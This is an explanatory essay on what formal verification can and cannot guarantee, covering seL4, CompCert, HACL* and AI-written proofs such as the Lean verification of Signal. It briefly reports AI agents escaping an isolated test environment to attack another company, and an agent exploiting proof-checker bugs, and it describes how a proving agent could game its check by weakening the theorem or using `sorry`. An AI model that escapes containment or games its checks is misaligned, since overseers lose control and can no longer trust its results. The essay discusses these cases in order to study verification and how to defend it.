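# How far formal verification can reach towards real-world safety and values

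## What a formal proof about a system establishes

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave axioms for deducing what a program does from its text alone, and engineers have since proved theorems about compilers and operating system kernels. Some AI researchers hope to carry the method much further, in an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out. Whether people can extend such proofs to the claim "this system will not harm people" depends on what a proof about software establishes.

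A specification is a precise written statement of what a system must or must never do. The implementation is the thing that runs, code on a particular machine. The proof itself concerns a model, which is a mathematical description of the implementation: the states it can be in, and the rules by which one state leads to the next. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule, and what it establishes always has the same general form:

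> Under assumptions A, every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S.

If the assumptions don't hold when the system runs, the proof guarantees nothing. If the model M leaves out something the real system does, the guarantee applies to a different system, and if the specification S omits some harm, the system can cause that harm even if the proof is valid. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used testing library, describes four levels of abstraction, from the properties people want down through the specification and the implementation to reality, with a substantial gap between each level and the next.

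### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a program moves money from account A to account B. The balances are whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and each request specifies an amount *m*. If *m* is at least 0 and at most *a*, the program subtracts *m* from *a* and then adds *m* to *b*. Otherwise it does nothing. The specification requires that the total *a* + *b* never changes and that neither balance falls below zero.

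A tester would try a few cases, say transferring 30 from an account that holds 100, then 0, then more than the account holds. But if each number takes 32 bits, two balances and an amount have 2^96 combinations, about 8 × 10^28. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all.

The proof gets round this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Here the invariant is that *a* + *b* = *T* (the opening total), *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 0. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give three conditions that turn an invariant into a proof of safety, and each of them concerns only a single state or a single step:

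- The invariant holds in every initial state. It does here, provided the bank opens both accounts with balances of zero or more.
- No step destroys it. After a transfer the total is (*a* − *m*) + (*b* + *m*), which is *a* + *b*. The new balance of A is not negative because the program checked that *m* ≤ *a*, and the new balance of B is not negative because neither *b* nor *m* was.
- It excludes a violation, which is immediate, since the invariant contains both clauses of the specification.

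By induction on the number of steps, the specification holds after one transfer or after a million, whatever the amounts.

Writing the proof also shows what each check in the code is for. Suppose the programmer had forgotten to require that *m* is at least 0. Tests with ordinary amounts would pass, but the proof would get stuck at *b* + *m* ≥ 0 because of a real bug. A "transfer" of −50 to an account that holds 20 would leave it at −30.

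Untested cases matter most when someone is looking for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but Kang and Kim recount that the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

The verified transfer program can still fail on a real machine. In the proof, *a* and *b* are mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, whereas a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If A holds 1 and B holds 2,147,483,647, transferring 1 from A to B makes B's balance wrap round to −2,147,483,648 on most hardware, leaving B deeply in debt. An audit routine that added the two balances in the same 32-bit arithmetic would miss the error, because the sum had already wrapped before the transfer and is the same afterwards.

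The proof was valid, but its model was wrong. Hoare had anticipated this problem. His basic axioms for non-negative integers hold for both infinite arithmetic and finite machine arithmetic, so he listed three supplementary axioms for what happens when one is added to the maximum value: the operation never completes, the result stays at the maximum, or it wraps round. The transfer fails under each of the three in a different way.

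| Treatment of 2,147,483,647 + 1 | A afterwards | B afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded integers, as in the proof | 0 | 2,147,483,648 | Both clauses hold |
| Wraps round (signed integers) | 0 | −2,147,483,648 | B falls below zero |
| Stays at the maximum | 0 | 2,147,483,647 | One unit of money vanishes |
| Program stops at the addition | 0 | 2,147,483,647 | A has paid and B has received nothing |

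The last row shows another limit. Hoare's rules establish what is true if a program finishes, but not that it will finish, so a program that stops halfway does not violate a theorem proved with them.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes the same fault in real code for binary search, the textbook method of finding an entry in a sorted list by repeated halving. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct, and then tested it, in his book *Programming Pearls*. The program finds the middle of a range by computing (low + high) / 2, and in a list of about a billion entries or more that sum can exceed 2,147,483,647 and turn negative. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program. His first repair for C was also faulty, because the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, and he had to correct the article in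 2008. Bentley's proof was informal, but a machine-checked proof over unbounded integers would also have succeeded.

The same bug can sometimes be attributed to either a wrong specification or a false assumption. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an article in the programming newsletter Computer Things, classifies the binary search bug under wrong properties, but also allows that "integers do not overflow" was an assumption that failed. The transfer program can be repaired in two ways. One is to change the code so that it also refuses any transfer where *m* is greater than 2,147,483,647 − *b*. The other is to leave the code alone and add to A the assumption that the total *T* is at most 2,147,483,647. Then *b* + *m* can never exceed *T*, and the old proof holds on the real machine. But somebody has to keep that assumption true, and a deposit feature added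 later could break it without any change to the verified code.

### What checks the proof

Engineers can check a claim like the one about the transfer in several ways. Testing runs the implementation itself on chosen inputs. It needs no model, but it covers only those inputs. Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite model can reach. With a total of 100, the two accounts have 101 possible states, and a model checker can visit them all, but the result doesn't cover a total of 101. An automated solver takes a logical formula, such as "some 32-bit values satisfy the invariant before this step and break it afterwards", and either returns such values, reports that there are none, or runs out of time. For the transfer program, it would return values like those in the overflow case. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which a person or an AI system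 writes a proof that may cover infinitely many states. A small program called the proof checker, or kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof.

The author's reliability does not matter, because the checker examines the finished proof. The checker itself must be correct, however, and it is part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to establish what it claims. Kang and Kim name four things that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish: that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the underlying logic is consistent, that the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and that the model matches the deployed system.

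Proof checkers occasionally fail. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 of Lean fixed three soundness faults found by AI-driven testing, and that an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. One defence is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, and Lean (2026) lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

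A sound kernel is not enough if the user has quietly added something else to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a very short but invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, and the compiled version of one text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition. Using this option adds an axiom, which Lean shows if the user checks which axioms the proof depends on.

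The software that runs a verified program can also contain bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million runs of a verified compression library on automatically generated inputs. The runs revealed no memory faults in the verified code but one in the Lean runtime it depends on. The runtime added 24 to a requested size close to the largest 64-bit number, and the sum wrapped round to a very small number, the same kind of error as in the bank-transfer example.

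### Rice's theorem and the reply to it

Some critics object that verifying the behaviour of AI systems is impossible in principle, usually citing Rice's theorem. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. It constructs a program that runs another program on a given input and then harms people. If the inner program is harmless, the combined program causes harm if and only if the inner one finishes. A general detector of harm could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

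Even a simple program can be hard to certify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody knows. The conjecture has no known counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any feasible test. Attackers have an easier task, because one run that ends in the forbidden action proves a program unsafe, whereas safety is a claim about all runs. The Σ₁ and Π₁ in Kang and Kim's title refer to this asymmetry.

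The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a single procedure that answers correctly for every possible program, which builders of verified software do not need. An engineer can write a particular program in a way that makes a proof possible. A reviewer can reject any program that arrives without a proof, though this means rejecting some programs that are in fact safe, perhaps including the Goldbach one. Kang and Kim compare this to mathematics, where people can prove particular theorems even though no procedure decides which statements are theorems.

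Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make the same reply for AI. They argue that if a finite set of models and operations provably has and preserves the property, everything built from that set will have it too. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that the undecidability results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also support this, since the obstruction rarely appeared except in programs built to produce it. However, random programs are a poor stand-in for AI systems, and an adversary would have reason to build a program that produces the obstruction.

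The reply therefore refutes the claim of impossibility, but it leaves open whether the systems people want are among those they can design for proof. Real computers are finite and therefore checkable, but this does not help much. A program with *m* bits of memory has up to 2^*m* states, and Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must spend on the order of 2^*m* steps on at least one such program. A feasible proof has to exploit structure that somebody put there, such as the check on *m* in the transfer program. Developers do not build such structure into a large neural network's billions of numerical weights, which training selects because they score well.

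To get around this, Melo and colleagues suggest leaving the network as it is and running a "judge" function on each output, then replacing any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee is then easy to prove because it is true by construction. However, they take the judge as given, and they say that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice.

Systems that rewrite themselves raise a further problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is a single-author preprint written partly against Melo and colleagues. It accepts that people can certify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether the certificate will still hold after the system next changes itself. This argument applies Rice's theorem to the change instead of the program, and the same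 answer is available, which is to permit only changes that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but anyone who chose to build only provable systems had already accepted that sacrifice.

Both sides of this dispute also assume that someone has defined harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* represents it as a single instruction, HarmHumans(), which a program either executes or does not. Pérez-Acle's proofs represent it as an operation named BAD, and the reply from Melo and colleagues treats it as whatever the judge rejects. The transfer program could be specified in two clauses because the thing to avoid was a wrong number in the machine's own memory. An injury to a person happens outside that memory. Before anyone can prove that an AI system will not cause one, M has to describe the people and surroundings that the system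 affects, and S has to define injury in terms of that description.

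## Software that has been verified in restricted domains

The best-known verified programs could mostly be specified without describing people or surroundings. The specifications for a kernel, a compiler or a cryptographic library only need to cover what happens inside a computer, and the driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14 run on a closed railway whose safety rules engineers already knew. Engineers completed these proofs before AI systems could help, so the projects also show how much work proof took without AI.

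### seL4 and proof by refinement

An operating system kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every program that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps this privileged code small by moving device drivers and much else into ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its C code is functionally correct, meaning that it does what a specification of the whole kernel describes and nothing else.

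Their method was refinement, which means proving that a detailed description of a system never does anything that a simpler description forbids. They wrote three descriptions of seL4 in the proof assistant Isabelle. The scheduler, which chooses the program thread that runs next, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification covers what the kernel does. Here the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
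- The executable specification covers how the kernel does it. The scheduler now searches queues of threads in order of priority. A tool generates this layer from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code does the same search with pointers and tightly packed bits, for speed.

To prove that a detailed machine M₂ refines a simpler machine M₁, the team defined a relation *R* that holds when a state of one corresponds to a state of the other, for example when the queues in M₂ contain exactly the threads that M₁ counts as ready. Then they proved this for every step:

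> If *R*(σ, *s*) holds and M₂ can step from *s* to *s′*, then M₁ can step from σ to some σ′ such that *R*(σ′, *s′*) holds.

If the two machines also start in corresponding states, by induction every run of M₂ matches some run of M₁. The executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

The team can therefore prove many properties of the simple specification and know that they hold for the C code without a separate proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, proved integrity this way, meaning that no program can change data it has no authority to change. The proof took 7.4 person-months, and they estimated that proving it directly about the C code would have taken ten times as long. Confidentiality was harder because refinement does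 not always preserve it. If the specification allows either of two outcomes, an implementation could choose between them based on a secret and still be a correct refinement. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the specification and updating the proofs.

They also extended the proof from the C code down to the binary that the processor runs. One tool translates the machine code into logic, and automated solvers then compare each compiled function with its C source. By 2014 this worked for every function covered by the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly, provided the compiler used a modest level of optimisation. At the optimisation level normally used for the kernel, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

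Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the seL4 kernel's C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, over more than a decade of deployment, though it has found small defects in every kind of code the proofs don't cover.

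### What the seL4 proofs assume, and where they stand

The 2009 proof assumed that the following were correct:

- the C compiler
- 600 lines of handwritten assembly code
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up
- the handling of caches, including the one that stores recent address translations
- the hardware

Where binary verification applies, users need to trust the tool that checks the compiler's output, but not the compiler itself. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the caches, the assembly code and the start-up code as places where faults may remain. Hardware can also behave differently from the formal model. In the model, an interrupt that the kernel has switched off never arrives, but Klein and colleagues often saw such interrupts on one development board. Anyone who read only the model would think that code to handle them was useless.

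The proofs also apply only to particular builds of the kernel. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, qualified the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel with "only when running on a single core". A multicore version exists but has no proof. The plan is to verify a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

Timing is another gap. The confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's memory, but not through how long operations take. In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) was still addressing obstacles to verifying a defence against such timing leaks. The kernel has verified upper limits on how long its operations take, but *The seL4 verification project* (Trustworthy Systems) gives these only for an ARM11, an old processor design.

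seL4's proofs cover hardware platforms unevenly. In 2024 the project counted 18 of its 32 configurations as verified, but some of these have more proofs than others. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, one 32-bit Arm board has the full set of proofs, down to the binary, whereas the 64-bit Intel version has only the functional correctness proof. None of the verified configurations covers address translation for devices, so a device that writes directly to memory falls outside the proof. Some gaps are closing. seL4's *Development Roadmap* lists the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as complete, and Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof by the middle of 2026. The project has also announced a functional correctness proof on RISC-V for the version that lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor.

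### What the seL4 proof cost

Published figures for the effort to build and verify the seL4 kernel differ because they cover different work. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and about 20 to prove it correct. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into proof specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification.

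*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a higher figure for verification alone, approximately 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA doesn't break this down, but estimates in the 2014 article add up to the same number: 20.5 person-years for correctness, 0.4 for an optimised message path, 4.1 for security and 2 for the binary. If that is the source, as seems probable, the figure includes several later proofs and leaves out the work of writing the kernel. The 9,300 lines also include unverified code. They consist of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the 2009 proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C.

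At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, the team proved about 680 lines per person-year. They expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof. In money, Klein and colleagues put the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 a line. An industry rule of thumb for a high grade of security certification, which demands less, is $1,000 a line. (The 2009 paper gave that figure as $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typo.)

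### CompCert

The seL4 team checked the compiler's output for one program, while CompCert is a compiler with a proof that covers every program it accepts. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version that compiles a large subset of C to assembly code for PowerPC processors, which are common in aircraft.

His theorem concerns observable behaviour, meaning whether a program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong" (by reading past the end of an array, say), together with all its input and output. Write *S* ⇓ *B* for "program *S* runs with behaviour *B*", and Wrong for the set of behaviours that go wrong. The theorem of semantic preservation is then:

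> For all *S*, *C* and *B* ∉ Wrong: if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*.

Under the theorem, if the compiler accepts a source program *S* and produces compiled code *C*, and *S* does not go wrong, then *C* behaves exactly as *S* does. So if *S* has been proved to meet a specification of its behaviour, *C* meets it too. The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong, and it allows the compiler to reject programs, so even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

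Leroy split the compiler into 14 passes and proved that each one preserves behaviour, so the whole chain does too. Some of the code in these passes has no proof. For example, one pass assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, and variables needed at the same time must not share a register. Good assignments are hard to find but easy to check, so unverified code searches for one and a small verified function checks it. If the check fails, compilation stops. The assignment is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity implies the desired property.

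The trusted base includes the formal definitions of the C subset and of PowerPC assembly code, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), and the tools that turn Coq definitions into a running compiler. Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work, while ARIA reports roughly 100,000 lines and six person-years. The compiler was still growing when Leroy described it, which probably explains most of the difference.

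CompCert has done well under heavy testing. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random C programs, found wrongly compiled code in every other compiler its developers tried. The seL4 project quotes their finding that about six CPU-years of testing revealed no such errors in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. Verification did not make the compiled programs much slower. On Leroy's small set of benchmarks, they ran 12% slower than those from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimisation level.

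The seL4 team could not simply have used CompCert, because kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard in places, and CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover code that breaks the standard.

### HACL* and EverCrypt

Cryptographic code suits formal proof because standards bodies have published exact definitions of what it should compute. HACL*, a library from researchers at Inria and Microsoft, implements common ciphers, hash functions and signatures in F*, a language in which programmers write specifications and proofs alongside the code. An automated solver does much of the proving, and a translator then turns the code into C.

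The proofs show that each function computes what its specification says and never touches memory it shouldn't. They also show that neither the path the code takes nor the addresses it reads depend on secret values, which blocks a common way of working out a key from timing. In 2017 the developers counted about 800 lines of specification, 23,000 lines of F* code and proof, and 7,000 lines of generated C. They trusted F* and its solver, the translator, the C compiler and the hardware to work correctly. They also assumed that the ciphers are hard to break, which the proofs don't show.

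EverCrypt combines HACL* with verified assembly code for particular processors. Because both versions meet the same specification, a program can use whichever is faster on the machine it runs on. Mozilla has shipped code from HACL* in Firefox since 2017, and the Linux kernel and Python also contain some.

### Paris Métro line 14

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers, so software had to control when a train could move, how fast it could go and when its doors could open. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part using the B method, a form of refinement in which engineers start with an abstract model and its invariants, then add detail in steps until a translator can turn the result into Ada code. At every step, a tool lists the statements the engineers must prove.

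The line 14 project produced about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved about 92% of these automatically. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later estimated that the rest took about seven person-months of human effort. That excludes writing the models, so it is not directly comparable with the 11 person-years for seL4, but line 14 has more than ten times as much code. The code is also much simpler to reason about because it runs in a fixed cycle of reading inputs, working out logical conditions and setting outputs, without the pointers and shared data structures that took up most of the effort on seL4.

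In 2007 the verified software was still in its first version, and users had reported no bugs. But the proof assumed that the sensors, brakes and computers worked as the engineers had modelled them.

| System | What the proof shows | Main assumptions | Size | Effort | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code matches an abstract specification; on some platforms also security and the binary | Assembly and start-up code, caches, hardware, a single core | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 with proof | 20.5 person-years for correctness, 9 of them on reusable tools | No reported functional defect in verified code since 2009 |
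| CompCert | Compiled code behaves as the source does | Definitions of both languages; parser, assembler, linker; Coq and its tools | 42,000 lines of Coq, later about 100,000 | 3 person-years, later about 6 | No wrong code found in six CPU-years of tests on the 2011 version |
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Code computes the standard function, safely and without secret-dependent branches | F*, solver, translator, C compiler, hardware, strength of the ciphers | About 7,000 lines of C (HACL* in 2017) | About 23,000 lines of code and proof | In use in Firefox, Linux and Python |
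| Métro line 14 | Control software keeps its safety invariants | Sensors, brakes, hardware, translation to Ada | About 86,000 lines of Ada | About 7 person-months on the proofs that needed people | No reported bug in the proved software by 2007 |

### What these projects have in common

All of these projects had a short specification or a good source for one. HACL* had published standards and CompCert had the C standard. seL4 fits this pattern least well, because its team had to write 4,900 lines of abstract specification, though this took only about four person-months.

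The interfaces were also stable, which matters because even a small change to verified code can require a lot of new proof. In seL4, a new system call that bundled existing ones together took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But adding a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages broke invariants throughout the kernel. Although this change affected less than 5% of the code, verifying it again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

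The designers also adapted seL4 to make it easier to verify. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them only at a few chosen points, so the team didn't have to prove that every operation survives an interruption halfway through. This can delay its response to interrupts. The safe upper limit on that response was 481 microseconds in 2014, whereas commercial real-time systems typically claim a few microseconds, though most of them lack memory protection.

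Four successes are weak evidence for what makes projects succeed, so failures matter too. Klein and colleagues recount that a project called Verisoft-XT set out to verify Microsoft's existing Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, but switched to a small idealised version. Hyper-V was much larger than seL4, so the failure can't be attributed only to its not having been designed for proof. The UCLA Secure Unix team did design its kernel for proof in the 1970s, but completed only 20% of the proofs in five person-years, and the design made the kernel ten times slower. Designing for proof helps, but it was not enough without adequate tools.

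Failures in these systems can do serious harm, which explains why somebody paid for a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any easier. A crash on Paris Métro line 14 could kill passengers, and a fault in a kernel or a cipher exposes everything that relies on it. If proofs became much cheaper, the severity of failure would matter less in deciding what to verify, but verification would still need a specification.

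### A web browser and a hospital triage tool

Web browsers have published standards, but the standards are enormous and keep changing. Developers also design browsers for speed and add features every few weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying a browser with 20 million lines of code would take about 29,000 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size. Effort would probably grow faster, since each new feature has to preserve the invariants of the old ones.

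Security failures in a browser can have serious consequences. ARIA notes that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Yet the verified code in Firefox includes its cryptography, where the specification is short and hardly changes. This fits the idea that engineers verify the parts of a browser with short, stable specifications and test the rest.

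A hospital triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, looks more promising at first. Engineers could keep it small and design it for proof, and preventing its failures could spare patients serious harm. If the hospital uses a published triage scale, they could prove that the tool applies it exactly, so that a patient whose recorded blood oxygen is below some threshold always goes into the most urgent group. They could also prove that the tool never drops anyone from the list.

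But the hospital also wants nobody who urgently needs treatment to wait too long, and that depends on what is wrong with each patient, what the nurses measure and type in, and how the staff respond to the ranking. No published standard defines urgent need precisely enough to prove things about it, and the scales are imperfect and get revised by doctors. A tool could apply its scale correctly and still leave a patient with an unusual heart attack in the waiting room.

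## How AI has changed the cost and scale of proof

Proofs take far less work now that AI systems can write them, though the triage tool would be just as hard to specify even if they took none. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app in four weeks.

### The loop between a model and a checker

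In an AI system that writes proofs, a language model receives a statement and proposes a proof, or the next few steps of one, and the proof checker accepts or rejects the attempt. If the checker rejects it, it returns an error message showing where the proof failed and what remained unproved, which the model uses to write the next attempt. Some systems also write the program, and revise both the program and the proof until the checker accepts the proof.

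In Lean, the claim that one bank transfer preserves the invariant looks like this:

```lean
theorem transfer_keeps_invariant (a b m T : Int)
    (total : a + b = T) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b)
    (enough : m ≤ a) (notNegative : 0 ≤ m) :
    (a - m) + (b + m) = T ∧ 0 ≤ a - m ∧ 0 ≤ b + m := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. The lines with named brackets list the assumptions, and the line below them gives the conclusion. The proof is the single word `omega`, which calls a procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers.

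The faulty version of the program never checks that *m* is at least 0, so its statement lacks the assumption `notNegative`. Without it, `omega` fails, and Lean prints constraints that a counterexample might satisfy, including *b* ≥ 0 and *b* + *m* ≤ −1. A model can use these to identify a negative *m* as the cause.

It can then remove the error in two ways. It can add the missing check to the program, which fixes the bug, or it can add `notNegative` to the statement as an assumption and leave the program alone. Lean accepts the proof either way, but in the second case the theorem no longer covers the transfer of −50, which the program will still carry out. An agent that can edit the statement can therefore "succeed" without proving anything useful. Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that fills any gap in a proof and produces only a warning. So engineers have to lock the statement in advance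 and reject any proof that relies on `sorry` or on new axioms.

With those precautions, nobody needs to trust the model, and even one that is usually wrong is useful. If each attempt at a lemma has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misinterprets a lemma will probably repeat the mistake, though the error messages help. Tests are a less safe filter because a wrong program can pass them, and the more programs a model writes, the more wrong ones will pass.

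Many agents can also work on a large proof at the same time once somebody has fixed the statement of each lemma. Each agent can then use the others' lemmas before anyone has proved them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team used language models and F\*, the language of HACL\*, to verify about 50 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. This produced over 100,000 lines of proof within weeks. Textbook algorithms are an easy case, though, because people worked out long ago why they are correct.

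### AlphaProof Code and Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal in Lean. This library is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which protects messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proofs are about compiled machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that nearly all phones use.

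They cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake by which two people agree on a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the secret that the two people agreed on.
- Authentication: each person is really communicating with the person they think they are.
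- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after an attacker loses access to a device, new keys protect later messages again.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team first had agents define in Lean what each AArch64 instruction does, how registers and memory work, and how a Linux process makes system calls. People and agents then drafted specifications for libsignal's cryptography. Proving properties of the specified protocol took just over 1.2 million lines of Lean, and connecting the specification to the binary, instruction by instruction, took another 5.3 million.

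People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. The prover agents worked on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel verified it against the approved specification. This prevents an agent from quietly adding an assumption, as in the transfer example.

To rely on the development, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. They have to trust the definition of AArch64 but not the compiler, because the proofs are about the compiler's output.

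The number of lines is a poor measure of how much the agents achieved, since they may take a thousand lines to prove something a person would prove in fifty. The published counts also differ. The summary attached to the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", about half the total in the paper.

The agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If "codebase" means the Lean development, that is around 65,000 lines, which is still a lot to read.

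### What the Signal proofs cover

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), Google DeepMind verified a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages between them. The proofs don't cover the rest of libsignal or the Signal app, and the builds that run inside WhatsApp or on an iPhone are different binaries. Tom's Hardware is therefore too generous in calling the result "a complete formal proof" of the code behind Signal's encryption.

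The paper also excludes key generation, which is a serious gap. In 2008 Debian, a widely used version of Linux, disclosed that its random number generator for cryptographic keys had been predictable for about two years, so an attacker could try every key it was likely to produce. Even a perfect proof of the steps after key generation would not have prevented this attack.

The team also did not verify the low-level cryptographic functions. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs represent them by contracts, which state what each function is assumed to do. The meaning of the theorems also depends on how they describe an attacker, which the project did in two ways. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so the attacker can intercept, replay and forge messages but can decrypt a ciphertext only with the right key. In a computational proof, the attacker is an algorithm with limited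 computing power, and the theorem limits its chance of success, provided that the underlying ciphers are hard to break.

The computational proofs cover confidentiality, authentication and both kinds of protection after keys are stolen, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The result for a future quantum attacker is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake. It could not have covered authentication, which in PQXDH still relies on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

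A proof is also worthless if its specification is so weak that any program meets it. To check for this, the team put two historical bugs back into test binaries, and the agents proved that each buggy version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove the buggy versions secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. But the team tested only two bugs, both already known, so the results don't show that the specification would exclude most others. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified.

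### Four weeks, and what they leave out

Kohli and Chaudhuri say that this kind of task has historically taken expert teams years, and the comparison with seL4 supports them. If the paper's nine authors had all worked full-time for four weeks, the human effort would be about eight person-months. This is a rough guess, because others may have helped and it isn't clear how much of the work of building AlphaProof Code falls within the four weeks. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that DeepMind had a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code.

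DeepMind has not disclosed the cost of the computing either. It did not charge Signal for the analysis, which was a research project, so there is no bill to estimate the cost from. The project shows that AI can save a great deal of expert time, but not how much a hospital or a small software company would have to pay for the same kind of analysis.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that most of the human effort in their work went into specifications, and write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The seL4 team, by contrast, spent far longer on its proof than on its specification.

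Work on specifications limits the benefit of further reducing proof effort. If specifications take a share *s* of the remaining effort, eliminating all other work speeds the project up by a factor of at most 1/*s*. For the Signal team, *s* was above one half, so even instant proofs would make the work less than twice as fast.

AI can also draft specifications, as it did here. Chaudhuri told *Wired* that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself. A person has to read at least the goals, and 26,000 lines of Lean take an expert a long time to read.

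### Signal Shot and SymCrypt

Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the same protocol and its implementation in Lean, but more openly and in stages. The first stage covers models of the protocol and the security properties they should have. The Beneficial AI Foundation funds the project, according to *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a post by Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification.

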